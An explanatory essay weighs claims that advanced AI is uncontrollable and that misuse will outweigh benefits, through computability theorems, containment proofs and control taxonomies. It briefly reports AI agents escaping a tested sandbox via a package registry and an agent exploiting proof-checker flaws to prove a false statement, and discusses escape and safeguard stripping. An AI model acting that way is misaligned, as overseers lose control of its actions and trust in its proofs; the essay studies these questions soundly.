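# Is Advanced AI Uncontrollable, and Will Its Harmful Uses Outweigh Its Benefits?

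## What do the two claims say?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that would otherwise require human thought. Its most capable form, general-purpose AI, writes text and computer programs, solves scientific problems and carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Two pessimistic claims recur in the debate about its future. The first is that people cannot reliably control advanced AI, meaning that neither the companies that build it nor the governments that regulate it can ensure that it does what they want and stops when told to. The second is that people will use AI for harmful purposes, such as fraud, cyberattacks or making weapons, and that these uses will outweigh the beneficial ones.

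Both claims are ambiguous. "Cannot control" may refer to a theorem about all possible computer programs or to the state of engineering in 2026. "Outweigh" may mean that harmful uses outnumber beneficial ones or that the harm from a single disaster could exceed all the benefits. People often treat evidence for one version of a claim as evidence for another, so the versions need to be separated before anyone can test them.

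### Control, containment and alignment

Control is the ability of people to determine what an AI system does, and to correct or stop it. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because a workout would do the passenger good. The service may improve at each step, but under delegated control the passenger no longer decides anything.

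Engineers have two broad ways of keeping an AI system safe, containment and alignment. Containment means preventing the system from acting on the world in harmful ways while still running it, for instance by cutting it off from the internet. Alignment means making the system pursue what its designers or users intend. Containment makes a system less useful because it limits what the system can do. Yampolskiy also reports general agreement that it is at best a temporary measure against superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment has an older difficulty: doing exactly what someone asks may not give them what they want. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) illustrates this with King Midas, who was granted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold.

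Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. Earlier writers treated this as a threshold that a system either crosses or does not. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a shift towards treating it as a matter of degree, and cites a scale from the research group Apollo Research that runs from "deviation", through severe damage that people can still contain with difficulty, to maximal and permanent damage. The scale is useful because a chatbot getting round one of its safety rules is technically a loss-of-control event, but does little to show that AI is uncontrollable.

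In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even authors who discuss loss of control at length rarely define what people stand to lose. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control of something they care about, such as a dependable food supply, through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control of it. One group may also keep control of a situation in which another group has lost it.

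### Four versions of the control claim

The two most sweeping versions differ in the systems they cover and in how much they rule out. One is that no single method works for all the systems it covers, and the other is that no method works for even one. G(m, s) means "method m guarantees that system s is safe".

- **The universal version:** there is no single m such that G(m, s) holds for every possible system s.
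- **The superintelligence version:** for every superintelligent s, there is no m at all such that G(m, s) holds.

The universal version could be true even if each system that anyone builds has its own method that works. Yampolskiy grants that an engineer can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code and control it completely. Proofs from computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and cannot do, bear on this version. They are meant to show that the question "would this program do harm?" is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly for every possible input. To refute the universal version, a critic would have to produce such an algorithm or find an error in the proofs. A critic could also accept the proofs but deny that they matter, because developers choose which systems to build and don't need to be able to judge all of them.

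A single design for a superintelligence, with a sound demonstration that it is safe, would disprove the superintelligence version. Without such a design, a critic can still challenge the arguments for that version. A common one is that a superintelligence would by its nature find a way out of any restraint. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) replies that a quick escape requires a flaw to exploit, the information and means to exploit it, and enough time before people respond. Whether a system has these depends on how its builders have set it up, not on its intelligence alone. This reply does not disprove the superintelligence version, but the version no longer appears true by definition.

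Yampolskiy concludes that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", never AI that is 100 per cent safe, and he holds that partial safety is not enough when human existence is at stake. Someone can accept that AI can't be guaranteed safe and still not know whether the chance of disaster is one in three or one in a billion. For most decisions, that probability matters more than the lack of a guarantee.

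A more modest version is that present methods are inadequate. This is an empirical claim, and developers could refute it by showing in tests that their safeguards hold over long use and under determined attack on the most capable systems they run. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still called alignment an open scientific problem in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. A late-2025 update in the same series, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had found that sophisticated attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time within ten attempts. Such findings strongly support the claim about present methods but hardly support the one about superintelligence, since better methods may replace those that fail this year.

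The last version, proliferation, concerns society. Even if one careful company could build a safe system, nobody could stop others from building or releasing unsafe ones. Much of the support for this version comes from open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters, the numbers that fix their behaviour, anyone can download, run and modify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that once the parameters are released, the risks spread across borders irreversibly, and that users can remove the safeguards relatively easily. According to the late-2025 update, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year.

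Yampolskiy reproduces an argument that presents the proliferation version as a theorem. Someone runs a provably safe program inside a simulated computer, reads its instructions, alters them to remove the safety properties, and distributes the result so widely that nobody can recall it. The argument shows that a safe design does not protect the world from an altered copy, but it assumes that someone has access to the program, wants to remove its safety properties and meets no obstacle. Laws, security measures and treaties are meant to make that assumption false, so a working regime that detects and stops dangerous projects would refute the proliferation version.

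### Two senses of "impossible"

All four versions can be stated using the word "impossible", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, says people use in two senses. In *On Doing the Impossible* (2008), he explains that it can mean that something has been mathematically proved impossible given specified axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that." He admitted that he had always used it in the second sense. He at first ignored the problem of making a superintelligence friendly to humans because it was "obviously impossible", but later took it up, considering it only extremely difficult. He contrasts such problems with building a perpetual motion machine, since people understand gears well enough to prove that no arrangement of them can run for ever under known physics. Problems in a field people don't understand feel just as hopeless,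 but that feeling doesn't prove they are impossible.

Yampolskiy quotes this distinction and sets out to show impossibility of the first kind. Only the universal and superintelligence versions of the claim could be impossibilities of that kind, because the other two concern particular tools and institutions, which people can change. A proof also applies only where its axioms hold, so a proof about idealised programs with unlimited memory and time may not settle what engineers can do with a real machine.

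The gap between the two senses also appears in current disputes. For *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including Yampolskiy. In his interview, he likened permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison works only if some theorem about AI rules out such control as the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion. The study compares his reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Those are forecasts and causal beliefs, which evidence can inform. Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern across the interviews,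 with the two sides in the debate over human survival rarely disagreeing about present facts.

### Three meanings of "outweigh"

The second claim is about misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. It starts from the fact that AI is a dual-use technology, meaning people can use it for both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, the same program that finds security flaws can help an engineer repair them or a thief exploit them.

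"Outweigh" could mean that harmful uses will outnumber beneficial ones, which surveys and usage records can help test. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. They also found that harms such as scams and blackmail are well documented, but that there is no systematic data on how common they are. Any count is therefore imprecise, but harmful uses would have to be extremely common to outnumber ordinary ones, so this is the least plausible reading of the claim. It is also the least interesting, because it ignores how much good or harm each use does, and one epidemic would do more harm than a million corrected essays do good.

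A better reading compares expected harm with expected benefit. Each is calculated by multiplying the size of every possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The relevant evidence is quantitative and covers both harms and benefits, such as losses to crime, lives saved by new medicines, and gains in output. It includes studies of uplift, which is how much AI increases a person's ability to do something, such as cause harm, beyond what other available tools allow. It also includes the offence-defence balance, which is how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with what defenders must spend to stop them. If AI helps defenders as much as attackers, a large rise in attempted attacks may produce little extra damage.

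The third reading is that one catastrophe could cancel every benefit. This is a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, and past experience is a poor guide to it. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, ten years would still pass without one about nine times in ten (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), so observers would learn very little from a decade without one. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of what novices can do with AI, near misses, and analysis of the steps an attacker would need to take. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the conjecture that some technologies would by default make the devastation of civilisation almost certain, belongs to this reading.

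The catastrophe reading and the expected-harm reading are equivalent if the harm from a catastrophe is finite, because that harm can then be weighted by its probability and added to the other harms. They differ only for someone who holds that no benefit could compensate for the catastrophe. Extinction is the usual example, since it would leave nobody to enjoy the benefits.

### From Joy to Yampolskiy

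Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made both claims, barely separating them, in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired* magazine. Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from the weapons of the twentieth century. An atomic bomb requires rare materials and closely guarded information, and it explodes once. The new technologies could copy themselves, and small groups could use them with knowledge alone, without a large facility. Joy called this prospect "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought defensive shields would be either too late or as dangerous as the things they guarded against, and he recommended relinquishment, or giving up the most dangerous lines of research. As a precedent, he cited the United States, which had unilaterally abandoned biological weapons.

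Joy came close to the misuse claim in one sentence of the essay, where he wrote that destructive uses of nanotechnology are far easier to create than constructive ones. That sentence is only about nanotechnology and how easy its uses are to create. It does not settle how often people would choose the destructive uses, how well others would defend themselves, or how large the benefits would be, all of which matter in any sense of "outweigh". Joy also thought it quite likely that molecular assemblers, machines that build objects atom by atom, would become feasible within twenty years. By 2020 nobody had built one. In a reply, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts foresaw a small nuclear generator in every home and pessimists foresaw nuclear apocalypse. Their example is a fair objection to confident forecasts of either kind, but a weaker objection to the catastrophe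 reading, because a decade without a catastrophe is weak evidence against one.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) moved the debate towards control. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that almost any goal would give a superintelligent system reasons to preserve itself, acquire resources and resist being switched off, so a mistake might be final. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) attributes to this school the view that if people switched on a superintelligence before solving alignment, they could never regain control or change its goals. If so, engineers could not make superintelligence safer by trial and error, as they did with aircraft and power stations. Bostrom nevertheless treated control as a problem to solve, whereas Yampolskiy contends in his papers and in the book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that it has no solution.

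### When an AI obeys somebody

The two claims are in tension, because misuse requires an AI that obeys somebody. A fraudster gains nothing from a system that ignores instructions. Progress in making AI follow its user's wishes therefore weakens the first claim and may strengthen the second. Joy's essay quotes, with some discomfort, an early statement of this dilemma by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski described two possibilities once machines do everything better than humans. People might let the machines make the decisions, and become so dependent on them that turning them off would amount to suicide. Or humans might keep control, but it would rest with a tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else. The second possibility is misuse on the largest scale. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026)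 describes a present-day counterpart of the first, passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI out of trust or competitive pressure.

Yampolskiy concludes that neither arrangement gives people both control and safety, because humans in charge may give malevolent orders and an AI in charge leaves humans with no say. However, his dilemma treats "humans" as one party. Constitutional government, professional licensing and divided military command are all attempts to let some people act while others can check them. His argument does not establish whether such institutions can work for AI.

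The two claims can also both be true. When somebody downloads an open-weight model and strips out its safeguards, the developer loses control of the model and the new user gains it, so the proliferation version of the first claim and the misuse claim apply to the same event. Bengio and colleagues also note that a person could instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe AI should be free of it. Misuse would then cause a loss of control.

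## Do theorems about computation prove that AI cannot be controlled?

The universal version of the control claim comes closest of the four to having a proof. It holds that no single method can guarantee the safety of every possible system, and the argument for it goes back to a result Alan Turing published in 1936. Few people dispute the mathematics, but there is disagreement about how much it implies about a particular system that engineers have chosen to build.

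### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some computer programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a counter with no instruction to stop. The halting problem is to find a single algorithm that can correctly determine, in finite time, whether any given program will finish on any given input. Turing proved that no such algorithm exists.

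Suppose a program, H, could always correctly determine whether any given program would finish on a given input. Somebody could then write a second program, G, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would finish when given its own text as input. If H returns "finishes", G runs for ever, and if H returns "runs for ever", G stops. When G is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H returns. H is wrong about G, which contradicts the supposition that H is always correct.

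If a program finishes, people can confirm it by running the program and waiting, but no amount of waiting can confirm that a program will never finish. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program, only a few lines long, that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸. Certifying that the safe will stay shut would prove the conjecture.

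In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from halting to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. He proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. One example is the property of answering every question politely. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M to the end and only then starts giving polite answers. If M never finishes, the new program never answers, so a perfect test for politeness would also solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem does not cover features of a program's text, such as its length, which can be checked directly.

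### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applied this reasoning to AI. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021, and newspapers covered it widely. The proof assumes a best case in which people have already defined harm to humans in exact code. It has four steps.

1. Suppose an algorithm Harm(R, D) exists. For every program R and every input D, it returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if not.
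2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), which runs T on I in isolation and then, if that run ever ends, carries out HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people in a finite time.
3. The isolated run can't hurt anyone. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise does not.
4. Harm, applied to HaltHarm, would thus return TRUE exactly when T halts on I. It would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible, so Harm does not exist.

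So far this is a result about all programs, and HaltHarm is a contrived one. To extend the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program, that its input, the state of the world, may contain any program, and that at least one of its possible operations harms humans. Under this assumption, no algorithm can predict for every state of the world whether even a single machine of this kind will do harm. They defend the assumption by arguing that a machine restricted enough for engineers to verify could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

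Their definition of containment is also strict. A machine is containable only if some strategy blocks it when it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. A strategy that blocks every program that looks doubtful fails this test, even if nobody is ever harmed. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect way to separate harmful cases from harmless ones, but safety does not require one.

The paper's own example, the busy beaver, shows that people can solve particular cases of a problem that has no general solution. A busy beaver is the program that leaves the most marks on its tape before halting, among all halting programs of a given size. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general. In 2016, the best known program with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining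 cases by working through the programs that mattered for the five-state problem, and proved that the best known program was the busy beaver.

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes the same point about AI. Engineers verify particular programs rather than arbitrary ones, just as mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have verified much larger programs, including an operating system.

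Such a proof can cover infinitely many cases without going through them one at a time. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain that the usual method is to find an invariant, a property that is true when the program starts, stays true after every step, and rules out the harm. Suppose a program sets a counter to 0, keeps adding 2 forever, and would do damage if the counter ever showed 7. The counter starts even and adding 2 keeps it even, so it never shows 7 and the damage never happens. We can know this without watching the program, even though it never halts. Nobody has found an invariant that would show the same for the Goldbach program.

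Testing a program is no substitute for proving it safe. Kang and Kim prove that if an AI searches programs for flaws and has any fixed rule for when to give up, it will approve infinitely many unsafe programs, however well it is trained. A better search finds more flaws within the same budget, but failing to find any still does not prove that there are none.

CSER also challenges the extra assumption, arguing that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but nobody concludes that humans are unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to compute for reasons. This part of the reply is weaker now than in 2021, because AI agents routinely write new programs and submit them for execution, which is the situation Pérez-Acle analyses. But nobody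 has to run every program an AI writes. A gatekeeper can refuse any program it cannot verify, though it would also refuse some harmless ones.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects to the use of Rice's theorem because it covers what a program computes, not how it computes it. Alfonseca and colleagues treat a machine as contained if its outputs do no harm, and Fox agrees that containment in this sense is undecidable. But Fox would also require the machine's internal workings to be safe. For example, a machine could write a secret into its memory, where an observer could read it, then erase it and give a harmless output. Two machines with identical outputs could therefore differ in whether they are contained, so Rice's theorem does not settle whether this stricter kind of containment is decidable.

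The objection is weaker than it first appears, because the HaltHarm proof does not need Rice's theorem. Kang and Kim give a version of the proof for harms that occur while a program runs. It requires that some unsafe program exists, and that running a simulation beforehand neither causes nor prevents the harm. Under Fox's definition, a simulation might itself cause harm if it wrote a secret into memory. For harms outside the machine, such as a forged payment, the requirement is easy to meet and the proof holds. Fox also proves that some properties not covered by Rice's theorem are undecidable, and suspects that containment is one of them.

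### Systems that always halt

If the trouble comes from programs that may run for ever, engineers could build only programs that always stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues develop this idea in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024; a version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025). They start with components proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety, which yields an unlimited number of safe systems. An ordinary neural network suits this approach because it always finishes after a fixed number of calculations for each input.

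They define safety with a judge function, which takes an input and the system's output and returns True if the output is acceptable. If every input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a checker can run the network on each of them and apply the judge, so whether the network is safe is decidable. The table shows what the check would involve at a billion inputs a second, with eight bits per character of text.

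| Length of input (L) | Characters of text | Inputs to check (2ᴸ) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 | 65,536 | under a thousandth of a second |
| 32 bits | 4 | 4.3 billion | 4 seconds |
| 64 bits | 8 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 580 years |
| 96 bits | 12 | 7.9 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 trillion years |

A computer can therefore easily check every input to a network that reads four characters, but no computer could do this for one that reads twelve, and chatbots read thousands. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable limit, but that many steps would take 38 million years at the rate in the table. They also mention that a checker can save time by examining whole regions of inputs instead of single inputs, because many networks behave linearly within each region.

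Shortcuts of this kind may work well on many systems, but none can be both fast and correct on all of them. Pérez-Acle proves that, for programs limited to T steps, any checker that is always right must spend close to T steps on at least one program. That program runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so the number of steps needed for real computers is astronomical. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that such cases are rare unless somebody constructs them deliberately. This is reassuring about cases that arise by accident, but less so about code written by an AI that is trying to get past the checker.

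Melo and colleagues offer a less demanding alternative, which is to apply the judge to each output as the system produces it. If the judge rejects the output, a filter replaces it with a harmless default. The combined system then satisfies the judge on every input without anyone having to test inputs in advance. The difficulty lies entirely in designing the judge. For a photo classifier that is supposed to give a probability, the judge only has to reject numbers below 0 or above 1, but for an AI that gives advice on chemistry, it has to identify which answers would lead to harm, depending on who receives them. Melo and colleagues leave the judge for others to specify.

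Their guarantee also weakens when engineers build an agent by running a model in a loop. The model halts after each piece of text, but the agent keeps calling it and may never stop. A judge that examines one output at a time can approve every step of a harmful plan. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. That restores decidability, though the judge would still have to assess entire sequences of actions.

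### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and the trilemma

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) responds to Melo and colleagues, granting that exhaustive search can in principle settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. But a general AI may rewrite itself, so the guarantee must hold for every finite configuration it could turn into. No algorithm can provide that guarantee, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as the memory cells of a computer at successive moments.

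The proof turns halting into a question about such structures. For any program M, a logician can write a description of a complete run that specifies the memory at the start, the change at each step and a final step at which M halts. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when M halts. If M never halts, the negation of the description is therefore true in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed all the statements true in every finite structure would eventually identify every program that never halts, and Turing's result rules out such an algorithm.

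Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be at once sound (never certifying an unsafe system), complete (certifying every safe one) and tractable (finishing in a reasonable time). Even a single finite system takes too long to check in the worst case, on the standard assumption that some problems need little memory but enormous amounts of time. For a sense of scale, chess has about 10⁴⁴ positions, each with a correct move, and no computer could examine them all.

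Engineers already deal with this trilemma by giving up completeness. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, may reject code whose data types don't match, even if it would have run without trouble. Programmers then rewrite the code until the compiler accepts it. The trilemma would rule out control only if people needed to certify every safe system, including those nobody wants to build.

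### Does safety require a universal verifier?

Self-modification makes safety harder to prove, because a proof about the current version of a system may not hold for later versions. Let Φ be a rule that turns each system into its next version. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every system whether Φ preserves that system's safety status. The main condition is that Φ makes at least one safe system unsafe. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, applied to the property "keeps its safety status under Φ" rather than "is safe". Gumbau Mezquita infers that a system can have a lasting safety certificate only if it has stopped changing its behaviour.

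This conclusion does not follow, because the theorem rules out an algorithm that is right about every system, while a developer needs a proof about only one system and its descendants. Consider a system that answers questions from a table and adds one entry every night, after the entry has passed a safety filter that has been proved correct. Its behaviour changes every night without end, but it stays safe because the first table contains only safe entries and no addition can introduce an unsafe one. The reasoning is the same as for the counter, with versions of the system in place of steps of a program. Gumbau Mezquita nearly concedes this, accepting that the theorem may not apply to a system that can change itself only through a small, fixed set of permitted transformations. Such a system must forgo every improvement outside the set.

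Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first. An adequate supervisor would have to be as general as the system it audits, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In proof-carrying code, the AI must attach a proof of safety to any action it proposes, and a small, fixed program checks the proof. Kang and Kim note that this check takes a bounded number of steps, however the AI found the proof. The supervisor therefore doesn't need to be as intelligent as the AI. The AI must wait for the result, however. Otherwise, as Gumbau Mezquita points out, its new version acts for a time before it has been certified.

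Any such checker will turn away some safe programs. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that every fixed, sound checker fails to certify compliant cases above some level of complexity. Pérez-Acle shows how to build one of these cases. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound checker can never certify it, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The checker has refused a safe program, but nobody loses anything useful. Pérez-Acle proposes that a checker should aim to approve every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, and ignore whether it approves any others.

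Safety therefore does not require a universal verifier if the people in charge can refuse any program that arrives without a proof. They would need one if they had to judge strangers' programs that they could not reject, as when a government finds an unfamiliar model already in circulation. In that situation the theorems support the proliferation version of the control claim, although the government faces it because the model has spread. Refusing everything unproved would also exclude every large language model today, since no developer has published a proof that one is safe in any broad sense.

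### Two arguments with other premises

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) argues that full alignment is mathematically impossible. It reasons that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry out any computation, so nobody can fully predict or control it from outside. The argument is weakest where it moves from unpredictability to uncontrollability. A grandmaster can't predict the moves of a strong chess program, but the program makes only legal moves, because its code generates no others. As a remedy, the paper proposes competing AIs with different goals, and argues that the chance of all of them turning harmful together would fall exponentially as their number grows. This holds only if the systems fail independently, which is doubtful if companies train them on similar data by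 similar methods.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) bases its argument on the time that verification takes. It proves that checking a system's safety over all inputs is coNP-complete. This means one bad input is enough to refute a claim of safety, but on the usual assumptions no method can always confirm quickly that there are none. The argument's main premises are that safety means a guarantee for every possible input, that the system is flexible enough to produce any pattern of behaviour, and that the error society tolerates shrinks towards zero as capability grows.

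The argument depends most on its last premise, because Yao's proof applies only when the tolerated error is smaller than the smallest error the system could have. With a looser standard, random sampling works. If one in a million of the inputs a system receives would trigger harm, three million random tests would reveal the problem about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Yao replies that powerful systems make many decisions and seek out unusual cases. At a thousand decisions a second, an error rate of one in a billion still means a failure every 11.6 days on average. This is a good reason to demand worst-case guarantees of a superintelligence, but not of a spam filter.

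Yao also claims that safe systems have measure zero among all possible systems, which means a random draw has zero probability of picking one. The paper's simulation fits this claim badly, since 186 of 50,000 randomly drawn simple systems (0.372 per cent) had less than a 1 per cent probability of causing a hazard. How rare safe systems are depends heavily on how strictly one defines safety.

### Guaranteed safe AI

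The most ambitious attempt to use proofs constructively is guaranteed safe AI, a programme that David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification within the model. The aim is a guarantee for one system in one setting, which the undecidability theorems do not rule out. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system from the start so that its safety can be proved, rather than build it first and look for a proof afterwards.

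Critics can accept all this and still doubt that the guarantee would be very useful. Somebody has to define harm in the specification, which is the same difficulty as with the judge function of Melo and colleagues. The world model is even harder to build. To prove that an AI will never help anyone make a weapon, engineers would need a mathematical account of what people can do with its answers, and no science provides one. The programme therefore looks most promising in settings people already understand well, such as power grids or cryptographic software.

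Kang and Kim list four assumptions behind a proof of safety. The program that checks the proof must work correctly, the mathematical theory behind it must be free of contradictions, the formal definition of safety must capture what people mean, and the model must match the system that engineers deploy. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a system can be unsafe despite a proof that looks valid. The first assumption can fail in practice. In 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed several flaws that AI had helped to find. An OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two ways of proving a false statement.

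An incident in July 2026 shows why a model must match the deployed system. OpenAI had tested and validated an isolated environment for its agents, but the agents got out through a package registry, the only component with even limited internet access. The tests had not covered the combination of flaws the agents used. A proof would have helped only if its model of the environment had included the registry with those flaws.

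The search for proofs has advanced more since 2024 than any other part of the programme, because AI now finds and formalises proofs of hard mathematical theorems. This could greatly reduce the effort needed to verify software. But better proof search does not supply a specification or a world model, because no proof can establish that a formal definition of harm is the one people wanted.

### What the theorems rule out and what they leave open

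The theorems rule out an infallible screener, human or machine, that sorts every possible program into safe and harmful. No increase in computing power or intelligence will change this, so a government should not plan on having such a tool. The theorems also rule out treating a clean test record as proof. Gumbau Mezquita describes a system whose designers keep extending their tests without end. At every stage, it passes all the tests so far but fails on the next case. The test results would not distinguish it from a system that is always right.

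The theorems do not establish that no method can control any superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues come closest, but they assume a machine that will run any program the world presents to it. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence must be like that. Nor has anyone produced a design for one that is both useful and provably safe, so the question remains open.

The theorems also do not establish how likely harm is. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee that a phone app won't start a nuclear war, and are rightly confident that it won't. They are confident because they know roughly what the programs do and how little the programs can access. Whether people could be similarly confident about a system more capable than its makers depends on how well they can oversee it, which computability theory does not address.

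## Can people keep control of systems more capable than themselves?

Engineers can refuse to run any program they have not verified, but companies want AI that is better than people at most tasks, and nobody can verify such a system line by line. Yampolskiy argues that people could not stay in charge of it. He defines the problem as how people can stay safe and in charge while benefiting from an intelligence greater than their own. Using the example of a self-driving car, he describes four kinds of control and tries to show that people lose either safety or control under each one.

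He chooses the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that worked there would also work on weaker systems. But even if nobody can control such a system, people may still be able to control one that is somewhat more capable than they are and does not rewrite itself.

### The order to disobey

Under explicit control, the car obeys an order to stop literally and at once, even in fast traffic. Designers of other machines make literal obedience safe by preparing the surroundings. A train brakes as soon as the driver releases the dead man's handle, which is safe because signals keep other trains off that stretch of track. The car example therefore shows only that obeying some orders literally is dangerous in some places.

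Yampolskiy tries to prove a stronger claim, that safe explicit control is impossible, and bases his proof on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). In his example, someone gives an explicitly controlled AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order. He distinguishes this from an order that nobody can fulfil, such as drawing a four-sided triangle, because following the order to disobey breaks it.

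The argument validly proves that no system can carry out every order that people can put into words. But this limit applies to a soldier as much as to a superintelligence, and it is harmless. A soldier who hears "Disobey me!" will probably stand still and ask what the sergeant means, and the sergeant is still in command. A computer can report an error, as a calculator does when someone divides by zero. Designers can also leave such orders out of the machine's command language, just as a car's brake pedal and steering wheel give the driver no way to express the paradox.

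When von Wendt and Ellen posted a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that its arguments were mainly about "grossly non-central semantics". The objection is fair for this step, because the paradox does not affect "stop", the order people most need an AI to follow.

### Delegated control

Under delegated control, the car takes the passenger to the gym unasked. The passenger has plainly given up control, but the claim that the passenger is also unsafe is disputed. Yampolskiy argues for it by attacking Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. The AI would then serve the values of this hypothetical, wiser humanity. Yampolskiy reasons that living people would not accept those values, so the AI would have to remake or replace those people. The wiser humanity might even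 conclude that nobody should have children, and the species would die out.

Yudkowsky's wording partly answers the objection, since the AI would have to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want. If people do not want to be replaced, that wish counts too. Nobody knows how to build such a system, but the objection does not show that a working one would be dangerous. A flaw in one proposal also does not count against delegation in general, because patients delegate control to surgeons, and savers to pension funds, without any extrapolation of their values.

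Yampolskiy also makes the general argument that a superintelligent adviser must have values different from ours, because an adviser with the same values would not be very useful. This confuses values with knowledge. A doctor can want exactly what the patient wants and still be useful, because the doctor knows which drug works.

Yampolskiy's own example of babies and parents weakens his argument, because it suggests that delegation can be safe when the stronger party cares about the weaker one. Babies don't control their parents, who are far more capable, but are much safer with them than without them. This is only limited reassurance about AI, because parental attachment evolved over millions of years and engineers have no method known to be as reliable for making an AI care about people. Yampolskiy is still right that if people delegate irrevocably, their safety depends entirely on the AI's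 goals, and they cannot correct a mistake.

### Protected or respected

Yampolskiy argues that implicit and aligned control mix the two extremes, trading some control for some safety without guaranteeing either. He concludes in Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI* that humanity "can either be protected or respected, but not both".

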